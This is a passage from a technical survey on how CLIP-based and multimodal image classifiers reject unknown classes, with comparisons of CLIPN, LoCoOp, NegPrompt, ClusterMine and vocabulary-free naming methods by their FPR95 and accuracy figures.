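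For image i and caption j, let s be the similarity to the ordinary caption and s_no the similarity to its negation. The probability that the negation fits is

p_no = exp(s_no / τ) / (exp(s / τ) + exp(s_no / τ))

The first of two losses pushes p_no towards 0 when the caption belongs to the image, and towards 1 when it belongs to another image in the batch. A picture of a dog on a beach should not match "a photo without a dog on a beach" but should match "a photo without a red car". Some of these targets are probably wrong, since a batch of 2,048 pairs may well include other captions that describe the picture.

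The second loss pushes each caption's embedding away from that of its negation. Both embeddings have length 1, so the distance between them is at most 2, which occurs when they point in opposite directions. The loss is 2 minus the average distance. Adding it raised average AUROC on ImageNet-1k from 91.0% to 93.1%. With handwritten negations instead of learned vectors, AUROC was 91.5%, so most of the benefit probably comes from training the encoder.

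Wang and colleagues propose two decision rules that need no tuned threshold. "Competing-to-win" takes the label with the highest ordinary softmax share and rejects the image if p_no for that label is above 50%. "Agreeing-to-differ" uses every label. It computes the probability of an extra, unknown class,

p_unknown = Σⱼ pⱼ × p_no,ⱼ

where pⱼ is the ordinary softmax share of label j, and rejects the image if p_unknown is higher than the largest pⱼ.

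Suppose a wolf gets shares of 50%, 30% and 20% for "husky", "malamute" and "poodle", with p_no values of 45%, 60% and 90%. Competing-to-win accepts the wolf as a husky, because the p_no for "husky" is below 50%. Agreeing-to-differ rejects the wolf, because p_unknown is 22.5% + 18% + 18% = 58.5%, which is above 50%.

Agreeing-to-differ has trouble with similar labels, as MCM does at low temperatures. If a clear photograph of a husky gets 33% for each of three breed names, and p_no is 40% for all three, agreeing-to-differ rejects the photograph but competing-to-win accepts it. Neither rule lets the developer choose how many images of known classes to wrongly reject.

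The published FPR95 figures come from using 1 − p_no for the top label, or 1 − p_unknown, as an ordinary rejection score with the usual 95% threshold, so they don't test these rules directly. On ImageNet-1k, FPR95 was 38.6% for the first score and 31.1% for the second, against 42.7% for MCM. Papers from 2024, including one by Nie and colleagues, copied the 31.1% from the 2023 paper without rerunning CLIPN.

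The comparison with MCM also mixes two base models. CLIPN builds on an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION data, while the MCM figure comes from Ming and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's CLIP model. A test that used the same smaller OpenCLIP model for every method found an FPR95 of 40.1% for CLIPN and 63.3% for the best scoring method that needs no training, but it did not include MCM.

Training took ten passes through CC3M, a public set of about three million captioned web images, on four consumer graphics cards. It uses no images of the task's known classes, so the method still counts as zero-shot, and users can write any label list afterwards. The system can embed both versions of each label in advance, so each image needs negligible extra computation.

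CLIPN and negative labels work better on different kinds of unknown images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares them on several sets. With the small photographs of CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, FPR95 was 50.7% for CLIPN and 72.1% for NegLabel. With street-view house numbers, it was 71.7% for CLIPN and 22.8% for NegLabel. The paper's own method, in which a language model supervises learned positive and negative prompts, reached 49.1% on CIFAR-10, but its lead over CLIPN there is smaller than the variation between runs.

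### Learning from a few labelled images

A developer who has some images of the known classes can train the model for the task. The usual starting point is CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged. Training adjusts the vectors until the labelled images match their class names best. This improves classification but teaches the model nothing explicit about unknown inputs, of which the developer has no examples.

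*LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses parts of the training images as substitutes for example images of unknown classes. A photograph of a dog, for instance, may also contain grass, sky or furniture. LoCoOp divides the image into patches, as GL-MCM does, and ranks all the known labels for each patch. If the photograph's correct label is not among the top 200 of ImageNet's 1,000, LoCoOp treats the patch as unknown. An extra loss then pushes the patch's softmax shares towards equality, so that no label stands out.

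The exact cutoff matters little. LoCoOp clearly outperformed CoOp even at 980, which leaves about one unknown patch per image. The method assumes that whatever surrounds the main object belongs to none of the listed classes. If a photograph shows objects from several listed classes, LoCoOp may train the model to treat one of them as unknown.

In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) cut 256 random crops from each training image to get harder examples. They kept the 32 crops that best matched the class name as known examples and the 32 that matched worst as unknown ones. They then trained 100 additional prompts, without class names, to match the unknown crops. The rejection score is the known prompts' share of the softmax, as in NegLabel.

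Training needs only three passes through the data, but preparing the crops takes a lot of computation. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that every crop has to go through the image encoder separately. With one image for each ImageNet class, there are 256,000 crops.

NegPrompt, from Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses no stand-ins for unknown images. It first trains CoOp's prompt and freezes it. It then learns two negative templates, which it combines with every class name to produce two negative prompts per class. Three losses shape them:

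- a known image should match all the negative prompts equally well;
- each negative prompt should stay fairly close to the ordinary prompt for its class;
- the negative prompts for a class should differ from each other.

The researchers intended the first loss to move the negative prompts away from known images. The loss only requires the matches to be equal, so they could all be strong. But when the researchers measured similarities after training, known images were closest to the ordinary prompts and unknown images were closest to the negative ones. The prompts have to be learned one kind at a time, because learning both at once raised FPR95 from about 26% to 90%.

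The table gives results on ImageNet-1k with the usual four sets of far unknowns.

| Method | Labelled images per class | FPR95 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 42.8% | 67.0% |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 35.5% | 67.0% |
| CoOp, scored with GL-MCM | 16 | 30.7% | 72.1% |
| LoCoOp, scored with GL-MCM | 1 | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| LoCoOp, scored with GL-MCM | 16 | 28.7% | 71.7% |
| ID-like prompts | 1 | 31.8% | 68.3% |
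| ID-like prompts | 4 | 30.1% | Not reported |
| NegPrompt | 16 | 23.0% | 72.1% |

LoCoOp's use of background patches lowers FPR95 by only two points compared with CoOp under the same score, and training takes 1.4 times as long. LoCoOp improves on untrained GL-MCM for scenes and textures, but not for iNaturalist's plants, where FPR95 rose from 15.2% with GL-MCM to 16.1% with LoCoOp trained on 16 images per class, and to 24.6% with one. LoCoOp is also slightly less accurate than CoOp, which Miyai and colleagues attribute to its use of background patches in training, since grass in the background can help to identify a dog.

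Bai and colleagues reported lower averages for ID-like prompts, 27.7% with one image and 26.1% with four, because they left out SUN, which the table includes, and discussed it separately. They found that 145 of 400 sampled SUN images showed known classes, which is a fair objection to the dataset. Still, LoCoOp did better on the same images, and with four images per class and GL-MCM scoring, its overall average was 29.6%, slightly better than that of ID-like prompts.

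LSN, the method of Nie and colleagues, learns three negative prompts for each class. Each should match its own class's images poorly and all other images well. Adding these to the positive prompts lowered FPR95 from 38.6% to 30.2% on ImageNet-1k and from 14.9% to 8.6% on a list of 100 ImageNet classes.

Nie and colleagues also tried one negative template for all classes, as NegPrompt does, but its FPR95 was 81.3%, compared with 21.9% for class-specific prompts. The methods' different losses probably explain why a shared template works in NegPrompt but not in LSN. In LSN, the template would have to reverse the meaning of whatever class name follows it, which CLIP does poorly. NegPrompt only needs prompts whose embeddings are slightly offset from each class.

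### More recent methods

Later few-shot methods combine several of these ideas. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), for example, uses some unknown prompts with fixed labels, which bring in human knowledge, and others whose labels the model learns. LAPT, which Miyai and colleagues describe in their survey, starts from the class names and retrieves or generates its own training images, so nobody has to collect labelled photographs by hand.

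The strongest recent results on far unknowns come from methods that add outside or artificial images. SynOOD (2025) generates unknown images that resemble the known classes and trains on them. Its average FPR95 on far unknowns is 17.1%. De la Jara and colleagues' layer-selecting network, which relies on outside images, reaches 18.9%.

Training has hardly improved the rejection of near unknowns. SynOOD's artificial images are meant to lie close to the known classes, but its average FPR95 on near unknowns is still 71.7%. NegLabel, which uses no training, had 69.5% in Tang and colleagues' tests.

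### Changing the label list after training

Training on a fixed set of classes could take away CLIP's main advantage, that users can edit the label list whenever they like. Li and colleagues tested this by training on images from only the first 100 ImageNet classes, then using all 1,000 class names as the label list. They call this open-vocabulary OOD detection. In ImageNet's usual order the first 100 classes are all animals, so the prompts were trained without images of the vehicles, tools and dishes on the full list.

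They also ran the test on four harder splits of ImageNet, such as hunting dogs as known and other four-legged animals as unknown. These are the average FPR95 figures:

| Method | Far unknowns, trained on all classes | Far unknowns, trained on 10% | Harder splits, trained on all classes | Harder splits, trained on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 38.9% | 45.3% | 24.1% | 37.4% |
| LoCoOp | 28.7% | 37.1% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
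| NegPrompt | 23.0% | 25.9% | 8.2% | 13.4% |

(The paper prints 51.7% as CoOp's first average, but its four results average 38.9%.)

NegPrompt keeps most of its advantage on far unknowns, and its classification accuracy falls only from 72.1% to 71.9%. CoOp and LoCoOp do worse than their untrained counterparts, apparently because their prompts had adapted to the 100 training classes. CoOp scores 45.3% against MCM's 42.7%, and LoCoOp scores 37.1% against GL-MCM's 35.5% (lower is better).

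On one of the harder splits, hunting dogs against other animals, NegPrompt's FPR95 rose from 7.6% to 19.9% when it trained on a tenth of the classes. MaxLogit, which uses the highest score before the softmax and needs no negative prompts, had an FPR95 of 8.7% on that split and averaged 11.6% over all four. This fits the earlier finding that raw similarity works well when the list covers one subject.

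Training doesn't limit a system to its original list of classes if the system learns a template that can take any class name. LSN's prompts instead belong to particular classes and work almost as well with the class name removed, so a new class would need its own images and training. ID-like prompts can conflict with classes added later: if crops of grass helped define the unknown and a user then adds "lawn", the old prompts will compete with the new label.

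Li and colleagues only tested adding classes. Users also delete classes, and a deleted class becomes unknown even though the prompts learned to accept it. A developer should test deletion separately, especially if the deleted class resembles one that stays on the list.

### Starting from images without names

Other developers have thousands of unlabelled images of normal inputs but no reliable list of what the images show. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) builds that list from the images.

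The method first groups the images into clusters by their CLIP embeddings, using 4,000 clusters for ImageNet. It compares every image with about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, then names each cluster with the word that best matches most of its images. Several clusters can share a name, which leaves about 1,500 known names for ImageNet. All the other words become negative labels, and the method computes the same score as NegLabel, but without grouping.

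Majority voting within each cluster removes stray matches, such as "sled" for a few pictures in a cluster of huskies. But clustering helps only slightly. ClusterMine had an FPR95 of 25.3%, against 26.4% for a simpler version that keeps any word chosen by at least 100 images.

Those figures come from a large CLIP model and six sets of unknown images that overlap little with ImageNet. MCM had an FPR95 of 35.2% and NegLabel 35.3% with the true class names. Adding 500 similar words to the true names left FPR95 at 32.8%, so having more names isn't the whole explanation.

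With a smaller CLIP model, the results depend heavily on the type of unknown. AdaNeg, which updates itself during use, provides the comparison:

| Unknown images | ClusterMine FPR95 | AdaNeg FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 68.5% | 74.9% |
| NINCO (near) | 54.0% | 60.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 30.7% | 29.8% |
| iNaturalist | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Textures | 67.7% | 21.4% |

ClusterMine also benefits somewhat from WordNet on this benchmark, because ImageNet's classes come from it. The mined names included 76% of ImageNet's labels. With a different corpus of 270,000 words, they included only 28%, and AUROC fell from 94.6% to 92.9%. That is still slightly above MCM's 92.5%, so exact names are evidently not essential.

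ClusterMine takes the list of known classes from clusters in the image collection instead of having a person choose them. If a shelter's collection of cat and dog pictures accidentally includes frogs, they may form their own cluster and add "frog" to the list. A person can read 1,500 mined names and delete the wrong ones. Someone also has to map the remaining names to the categories the task needs, such as "tabby" and "Siamese cat" to "cat".

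### Choosing how much to train

Without training, the developer can change the label list freely and has little to prepare. NegLabel, which uses no training, has an FPR95 of 25.4% on ImageNet-1k. This is better than LoCoOp's and only slightly worse than NegPrompt's, both of which train on 16,000 labelled images. The developer loses about five percentage points of classification accuracy and needs a corpus that includes words for the likely unknowns.

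**One-time general training**, as in CLIPN, also lets the class list change freely and doesn't require words for the unknowns. CLIPN's 31.1% is worse than NegLabel's figure, so this approach makes most sense where a corpus is likely to fail, as with new products. The training has to be repeated for each new base model. Wang and colleagues caution that they don't know how well CLIPN works on specialised images, such as medical and satellite images.

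Training per task gives the best accuracy on the known classes and may help most when the images look unlike web photographs, though tests on ImageNet can't confirm that. It requires labelled images and a new round of training whenever the task changes substantially. A factory with a dozen stable products and plenty of pictures of each can easily meet both requirements. A photo app whose users type in their own labels can't collect images for every list, so it would have to use an untrained method, CLIPN, or templates that carry over to new names, like NegPrompt's.

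## Enlarging the label list or letting the model name the object

Rejection is needed because a label list leaves out some classes. A developer might try to avoid the problem by listing every noun, or by dropping the list and letting a generative model name the object. A user with fixed categories would still need a way to handle objects outside them, but better naming could make mistakes rarer.

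### Adding more nouns

With a long enough list, a photograph of a frog could simply get the label "frog". The system could return any of the extra labels as an answer, unlike negative labels, which it never returns.

Miller and colleagues tested this by adding WordNet nouns to ImageNet's 1,000 class names. Each added noun shared a grandparent with an existing class in WordNet's hierarchy, but not a parent, so that it was related to ImageNet's classes but not too closely. Over ten random selections of nouns, both accuracy and the ability to reject unknown images fell as the list grew.

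Accuracy could only have fallen or stayed level in this test, because the images still came from the original 1,000 classes. If the correct label scores below another label on a short list, it also does so on a longer list that contains both. The test therefore measures how much accuracy drops when labels are added, but not how much the added labels help when an image shows a newly listed object.

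### Extensibility and stability

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured both sides. They divided a dataset's classes into groups, such as five insects or five flowers, and merged the groups one at a time. Their measure of **extensibility** adds each group's names and images together:

extensibility = average over random orders of (1/N) × Σᵢ accuracy(V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vᵢ)

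Here N is the number of groups, and V₁ to Vᵢ are the groups merged so far. **Stability** measures accuracy on the images of one group when only the names of the other groups are added, so any loss comes from the extra labels. For CLIP-B/16, the table compares both measures with the average accuracy when each group has its own short list of labels.

| Classes | Separate lists | Extensibility | Stability |
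|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, 20 groups of 5 | 79.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet, 13 groups of 20 | 83.5% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet animals, 17 groups of 4 | 79.5% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet merged | 74.7% | 56.6% | 43.3% |
| Flowers, pets and cars merged | 72.3% | 69.6% | 72.3% |

ResNet-101, an older type of image encoder, lost more on CIFAR100, 12.9 points by the first measure and 13.4 by the second. These averages include the early steps, when the list is still short, so the loss with the full list is larger. CLIP-B/32 classified 81.2% of the insect images correctly when given only the five insect names, but 57.0% when given all 100 names.

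The kind of label matters more than the number of labels. Merging datasets of flowers, pets and cars left stability unchanged, because models rarely mistake a car for a pansy. Extensibility still fell by 2.7 points, probably because the larger and harder datasets count for more once the images are pooled. Merging three general datasets lowered stability by 31.4 points. Some of that loss comes from the scoring. CIFAR10 has the class "cat" and ImageNet has "tiger cat", and the test counts "tiger cat" as wrong for a CIFAR10 cat even if the description is accurate. A list of every noun would contain many such overlaps.

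Ren and colleagues also searched for the words that would lower accuracy most. Adding just "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" to the ten CIFAR10 labels reduced it by 52.7 points. These are worst cases, so a typical noun would do far less damage. Two of the three are arguably correct, since Equidae is the horse family and CIFAR10's tiny, blocky images could fairly be called bitmaps. A dictionary contains many words like these, which are true of a photograph but useless as an answer.

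### Why longer lists cause mistakes

When CLIP classifies an image correctly, the margin is usually small. On CIFAR100, Ren and colleagues found that the similarity between an image and its correct label averaged 0.26, compared with 0.20 over all pairs of images and labels. The median gap between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong one was 0.005.

Suppose a photograph of a couch has similarities of 0.270 with "couch", 0.240 with "table" and 0.220 with "lamp". The developer then adds "sofa", which matches at 0.268, and "living room", which matches at 0.274. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax gives these shares:

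| Label list | Top answer | Its share | Share for "couch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| couch, table, lamp | couch | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| The same, plus "sofa" | couch | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| The same, plus "sofa" and "living room" | living room | 44.3% | 29.7% |

Adding "sofa" to the label list doesn't change the answer, but it splits the probability between labels, as "laptop" and "notebook" do in ImageNet. The answer does change, by a margin of 0.004, when "living room" is added.

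Each extra label is another chance for this to happen. If every added label had a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating the correct one, and these chances were independent, 100 extra labels would spoil about 10% of the correct answers and 1,000 would spoil 63%. Real labels are much less uniform. On CIFAR100, adding the names of the other groups lowered CLIP-B/32's accuracy by an average of 21 points on medium-sized mammals but only half a point on flowers.

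Longer lists probably hurt rejection too, because known images get lower top shares and unknown ones have more labels to match by accident.

Generative models also make more mistakes when the options are similar or numerous. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to classify 625 ImageNet photographs using different sets of options. Judged by ImageNet's original labels, it was 99.6% accurate when the three wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were easily confused with the right one, and 74.7% when it was given all 1,000 class names.

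Better descriptions of the labels help a little. Ren and colleagues searched a collection of 12 million captioned images for captions that suited each class, then mixed the captions' embeddings into the label's embedding. This doubled the median gap to 0.01, but extensibility on CIFAR100 rose only from 69.6% to 70.9% for CLIP-B/32, and from 72.6% to 72.9% for CLIP-B/16.

### Naming without a list

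In **vocabulary-free classification**, the user supplies an image but no labels. An early method, CaSED, searches a large database for captions that match the image, extracts candidate names from them and uses CLIP to choose one. *Seeing the Undefined* (2024) argues that this amounts to using a larger set of labels, and that one label per image is too few for many tasks. A generative multimodal model, which takes images and text and writes text, can produce a name without searching a database.

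Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 such models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets. Marking the answers is difficult because "sofa" is as good as "couch", so they used four measures:

- **Text inclusion** checks whether the answer contains the exact class name.
- **Llama inclusion** uses a small language model, Llama 3.2, to judge whether the answer fits the class name.
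- **Semantic similarity** compares the text embeddings of the whole answer and the class name.
- **Concept similarity** does the same for each part of the answer and keeps the highest value, so that a wordy sentence isn't penalised.

This table shows three of the measures for Qwen2VL 7B, one of the better models. The last column shows SigLIP's accuracy when given the list of class names.

| Images | Exact name | Accepted by Llama | Concept similarity | SigLIP with the list |
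|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and scenes | 46.4% | 78.7% | 76.0 | 81.8% |
| Textures, actions, satellite images | 10.3% | 42.6% | 49.8 | 61.7% |
| Flowers, dishes, pets | 34.6% | 64.0% | 62.9 | 92.6% |
| Car and aircraft models | 0.8% | 63.0% | 43.4 | 69.2% |

Free naming scores almost as well as choosing from the list on everyday objects, but the gap is much wider for flowers, dishes and pets. The 63.0% for cars and aircraft is misleading, because Llama counts vague but true answers as correct. LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 76.7% on them, higher than SigLIP, without giving the exact name once. Its concept similarity was only 32.4, which suggests that it mostly gave answers like "car" and "airplane".

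### Vague, mistaken and ambiguous names

Conti and colleagues sorted the answers into four types by whether Llama labeled them correct and by their concept similarity. For a photograph of a pug, "pug" is correct and specific, "dog" is correct but generic, "pomeranian" is wrong but specific, and "sofa" is wrong and generic. They set the cutoff between specific and generic at a concept similarity of 0.6, which they describe as arbitrary.

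Wrong granularity was common on the specialised datasets. Adding "Be specific" to the question made all the models worse, but naming the subject helped. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" turned an average of 12.5% of generic answers into specific ones. However, the user must already know that the picture shows a flower, which narrows the possible answers much as a label list does.

The models were better at telling similar objects apart, such as a euphonium and a trombone, when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the Qwen2VL models' specific correct answers by up to 13 points. Newer versions built for reasoning gave 6.6 points more correct answers on average, but also 3.7 points more specific wrong answers.

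Some apparent errors came from ambiguous labels. A model might answer "bed" for a photograph labelled "bedroom", or name a different object in the picture. When Conti and colleagues used another model to tag everything in the images, 30% to 60% of the answers marked wrong matched a tag. The tags may contain mistakes too, so this is only a rough estimate of how many answers were reasonable.

More recent work suggests that models can often produce a more specific name than the one they give. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5VL-7B on the same specialised datasets. On cars and aircraft, 74.5% of its answers were generic and 8.1% were wrong. Taking the best of 64 attempts at each image reduced these figures to 24.6% and 0.2%. Picking the best attempt requires knowing the correct answer, so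 the lower figures show what the model could produce rather than what a user would get.

They then trained the model on 3,000 bird photographs, rewarding each answer that was at least as specific as the best of ten attempts. The table shows how the training changed its answers on other subjects. "Nearly specific" means a close parent category, such as "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler.

| Answers | Flowers, dishes, pets: before | After | Cars and aircraft: before | After |
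|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 39.5% | 69.0% | 4.0% | 26.2% |
| Nearly specific | 4.3% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 54.2% |
| Generic | 39.4% | 10.7% | 74.5% | 5.1% |
| No answer | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 15.2% | 8.1% | 14.5% |

The model gave more specific answers on flowers, dishes and pets without making more errors, but its wrong answers nearly doubled on cars and aircraft. The few cases where it had declined to answer also disappeared, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the model to abstain when it can't identify something.

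### Naming every region of an image

Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, so a missing label affects part of the picture. Reichard, Rizzoli and colleagues (2025), in *From Open-Vocabulary to Vocabulary-Free Semantic Segmentation*, describe a hotel room with a bathtub in the middle. If "bathtub" isn't on the list, the model may label those pixels "bed". They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because users must list the objects in a scene before using a tool often meant to discover them.

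Their system first uses the image tagger RAM to name the objects, then passes those names to CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts any list of class names. They score it by mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover, calculated for each class and then averaged.

| Source of the labels | ADE20K, 150 classes | Pascal VOC, 20 classes |
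|---|---|---|
| Full list of class names | 31.8 | 94.6 |
| Generated names, exact matches only | 15.6 | 47.5 |
| Generated names, each mapped to the closest class | 18.8 | 81.8 |

On Pascal VOC, most of the loss came from wording, since mapping the tagger's names to the closest classes recovered much of it. On ADE20K, mapping hardly helped because the tagger had missed too many objects. Even after mapping, it found only 46% of the classes in each image. In simulations, missing names did far more harm than extra ones.

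When Reichard and colleagues also gave CAT-Seg only the names of the classes present in each ADE20K image, its score rose from 31.8 to 45.5. Using a perfect tagger would therefore work better than using the full list, because it would remove the labels that compete with the right ones.

### Matching the name back to a list

A name generated by the model is enough if a person will read it, but the animal shelter still has to turn each name into "cat", "dog" or a rejection. A simple rule is to embed the generated name and each label as text, find the label with the highest cosine similarity, and reject the image if that similarity is below a threshold. This is the same procedure as scoring an image against the label list, except that it compares the labels with the generated name instead of the image.

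For the list {cat, dog}, the system would have to handle answers like these:

| Generated name | Correct decision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "tabby" | Accept as "cat" | The system must know that a tabby is a cat |
| "wolf" | Reject | "Wolf" is close in meaning to "dog" |
| "animal" | Can't tell | The name is too broad to decide |
| "frog" | Reject | None, if the threshold is sensible |

The model may also give a name too vague to identify one label. A name supports a label only if it means the same thing or something narrower. "Animal" is true of a cat, a dog and a frog, so the system would have to prompt the model again or check the image again.

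Similar words don't always refer to similar things, either. Kisel and colleagues found that with one text encoder, the closest ImageNet classes to "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap". If "lens cap" were missing from the label list, a model's correct answer of "lens cap" could be matched to "swimming cap".

The best cutoff for matching generated names to classes varies with the class list. When Reichard and colleagues discarded generated names that were too far from any class, the best cutoff was between 0.6 and 0.7 on three sets of classes, 0.5 on another and 0.1 on Pascal VOC. They suggest that longer lists need stricter matching. A developer would have to choose the cutoff for each list, as with an image score.

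Benchmarks often hide this decision by mapping every name to some class. Using such a mapping, Kisel and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL scored higher on ImageNet when it named objects freely (68.7%) than when its prompt listed all 1,000 class names (63.9%). GPT-4o scored lower when it named objects freely (70.9% against 75.4%). Earlier research had found that free naming gave worse results, which Kisel and colleagues attribute to crude string matching.

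Even with the names in their prompts and instructions to choose one, the models sometimes gave a name that wasn't there. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images and found 1,345 that no ImageNet label fits. Off-list answers were more common on those images:

| Model | Off-list answers, all images | Off-list answers, no label fits |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.4% |
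| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 42.5% |

The study maps these answers to the closest class, which raises accuracy but discards a possible sign that the image is unknown. When no label fits, it counts any answer as correct, so it does not reward rejection.

An off-list name from GPT-4o is, on its own, a weak sign that an image shows an unknown class. Rejecting every image that gets one would keep about 95% of the known images but still accept 84% of the unknown ones. That is about as bad as MCM's FPR95 on near unknowns, though the two figures come from different images. Some off-list names are synonyms for listed ones, so accepting those and rejecting the rest should work better.

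### When naming is more useful than rejecting

Free naming suits tasks where nobody can list the possible objects in advance and a wrong or vague name does little harm. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) describes one such task, an educational game that names the main object in a picture. The game would be of little use if it rejected pictures of objects that weren't on a list. For animals and plants, it aims to give the species, which teaches a child more than a general name like "bird" would.

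Letting the model name the object also works well when a person checks the names. Kisel and colleagues showed annotators suggestions from GPT-4o and other sources for images whose original ImageNet label appeared to be wrong. In about half of these cases, the annotators either replaced their earlier label with GPT-4o's or kept both. The model was wrong too often to label the images on its own, but its suggestions exposed many human mistakes.

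Where the categories are fixed and errors are serious, as at the shelter, the system should reject unknown classes first. It can then use a generative model to name the objects in the rejected images only. If the model labels a frog as a toad, the animal still doesn't go to the cat or dog building, and the staff have a better idea of what arrived.

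## Checking whether pretraining covered the classes

What a model learned about frogs in pretraining affects how well a system can reject a frog as unknown or name it afterwards. Before using CLIP on a new kind of image, a developer should check whether it recognises both the listed classes and the unlisted ones that are likely to appear. Both checks are needed because a model may recognise every breed on a shelter's list and still have learned almost nothing about an unlisted animal such as the tayra.

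### How coverage changes the scores

Poor coverage of a listed class leads to wrong rejections. Suppose a list has 100 labels, including "dog" and "tayra". A photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with each of the other labels, which gives an MCM score of 0.0110 at a temperature of 1. If few pretraining captions mentioned tayras, a photograph of one might have a similarity of only 0.23 with its own label and 0.20 with each of the others. Its score is then 0.0103, the same as that of an unknown image with a similarity of 0.23 with one label and 0.20 with the rest, so no threshold can accept the tayra and reject the unknown image.

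Good pretraining coverage of an unlisted class helps most when a negative label names that class. Suppose a frog matches the known label "dog" at 0.22 and the negative label "frog" at 0.30. At a temperature of 0.01, and counting only those two labels, "dog" gets a softmax probability of 0.03%, so the system rejects the frog. If pretraining covered tayras poorly, an unlisted tayra might match "dog" at 0.24 and the negative label "tayra" at 0.23. "Dog" would get 73%, and the system may well accept the tayra as a dog even though the developer guessed the right negative label.

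Without negative labels, the effect is harder to predict. The model may correctly reject an unfamiliar object because it matches every known label weakly, or it may accept the object because it looks enough like a known class.

### How often a concept appears in the captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often that concept appears in the pretraining data. They searched for 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets in public pretraining datasets, the largest of which had about 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept's words and an automatic tagger found the concept in the image. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had none of these concepts in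 common.

CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here b is the gain from ten times as many examples. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern held for several model sizes, for both classification and retrieval, and for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

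More than two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were almost absent from pretraining data. They built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a wormsnake is probably also harder to tell from other snakes than a teapot is from other kitchenware.

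Concept frequencies were similar across datasets that different groups had collected in different ways, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. If a model's pretraining data is private, a developer can therefore roughly estimate its coverage by counting how often each concept appears in a public dataset.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on captioned photographs whose objects had each appeared in the pretraining data but never all together. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as often as it did for familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' pretraining frequencies predicted how often it succeeded. If one object appears a million times and another 100 times, this mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000, so a single rare object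 lowers the expected success rate considerably.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations do matter, even for common objects. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words appear together more often than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log(p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)))

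If "dog" and "beach" each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they appear together in 0.05%, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. A pair that appears together less often than expected by chance has a negative PMI.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet class with some other object. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the lowest. They then pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs and found a gap of 10 points. A much larger model reduced the gap on the generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Training on pasted images nearly closed the gap for other pasted images but made little difference on the generated ones.

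These two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. In retrieval, the caption can mention both objects, so recognising either one helps. Qu and Xie asked for the name of one object, so the other was a distraction. Classifying against a label list is closer to Qu and Xie's task. A dog beside a snowplough may match "dog" less well than a dog on a sofa does, and a system that rejects weak matches may then reject the image.

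All three studies measured accuracy or retrieval, and none reports how AUROC or FPR95 changes with the frequency of the known or unknown classes. Models probably do wrongly reject rare listed classes more often, but these results don't show how much more often.

### Textures and satellite images

In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) measured rejection on subjects that CLIP handles poorly. They use "zero-shot shift" for tasks whose classes or images don't align with the image-text pairs in CLIP's pretraining. Their examples are close-ups of textures, with 23 known kinds such as "pitted" and "woven", and satellite images, with 19 known kinds of land use or landmark. In both, the near unknowns are the remaining classes of the same dataset.

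They compared zero-shot CLIP-B/16 with two classifiers trained on labelled images of the known classes. One was ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a linear probe, a single layer trained on CLIP's image embeddings while CLIP itself stays unchanged. The last column of the table shows COOkeD, which combines all three. The rejection score is the largest softmax probability.

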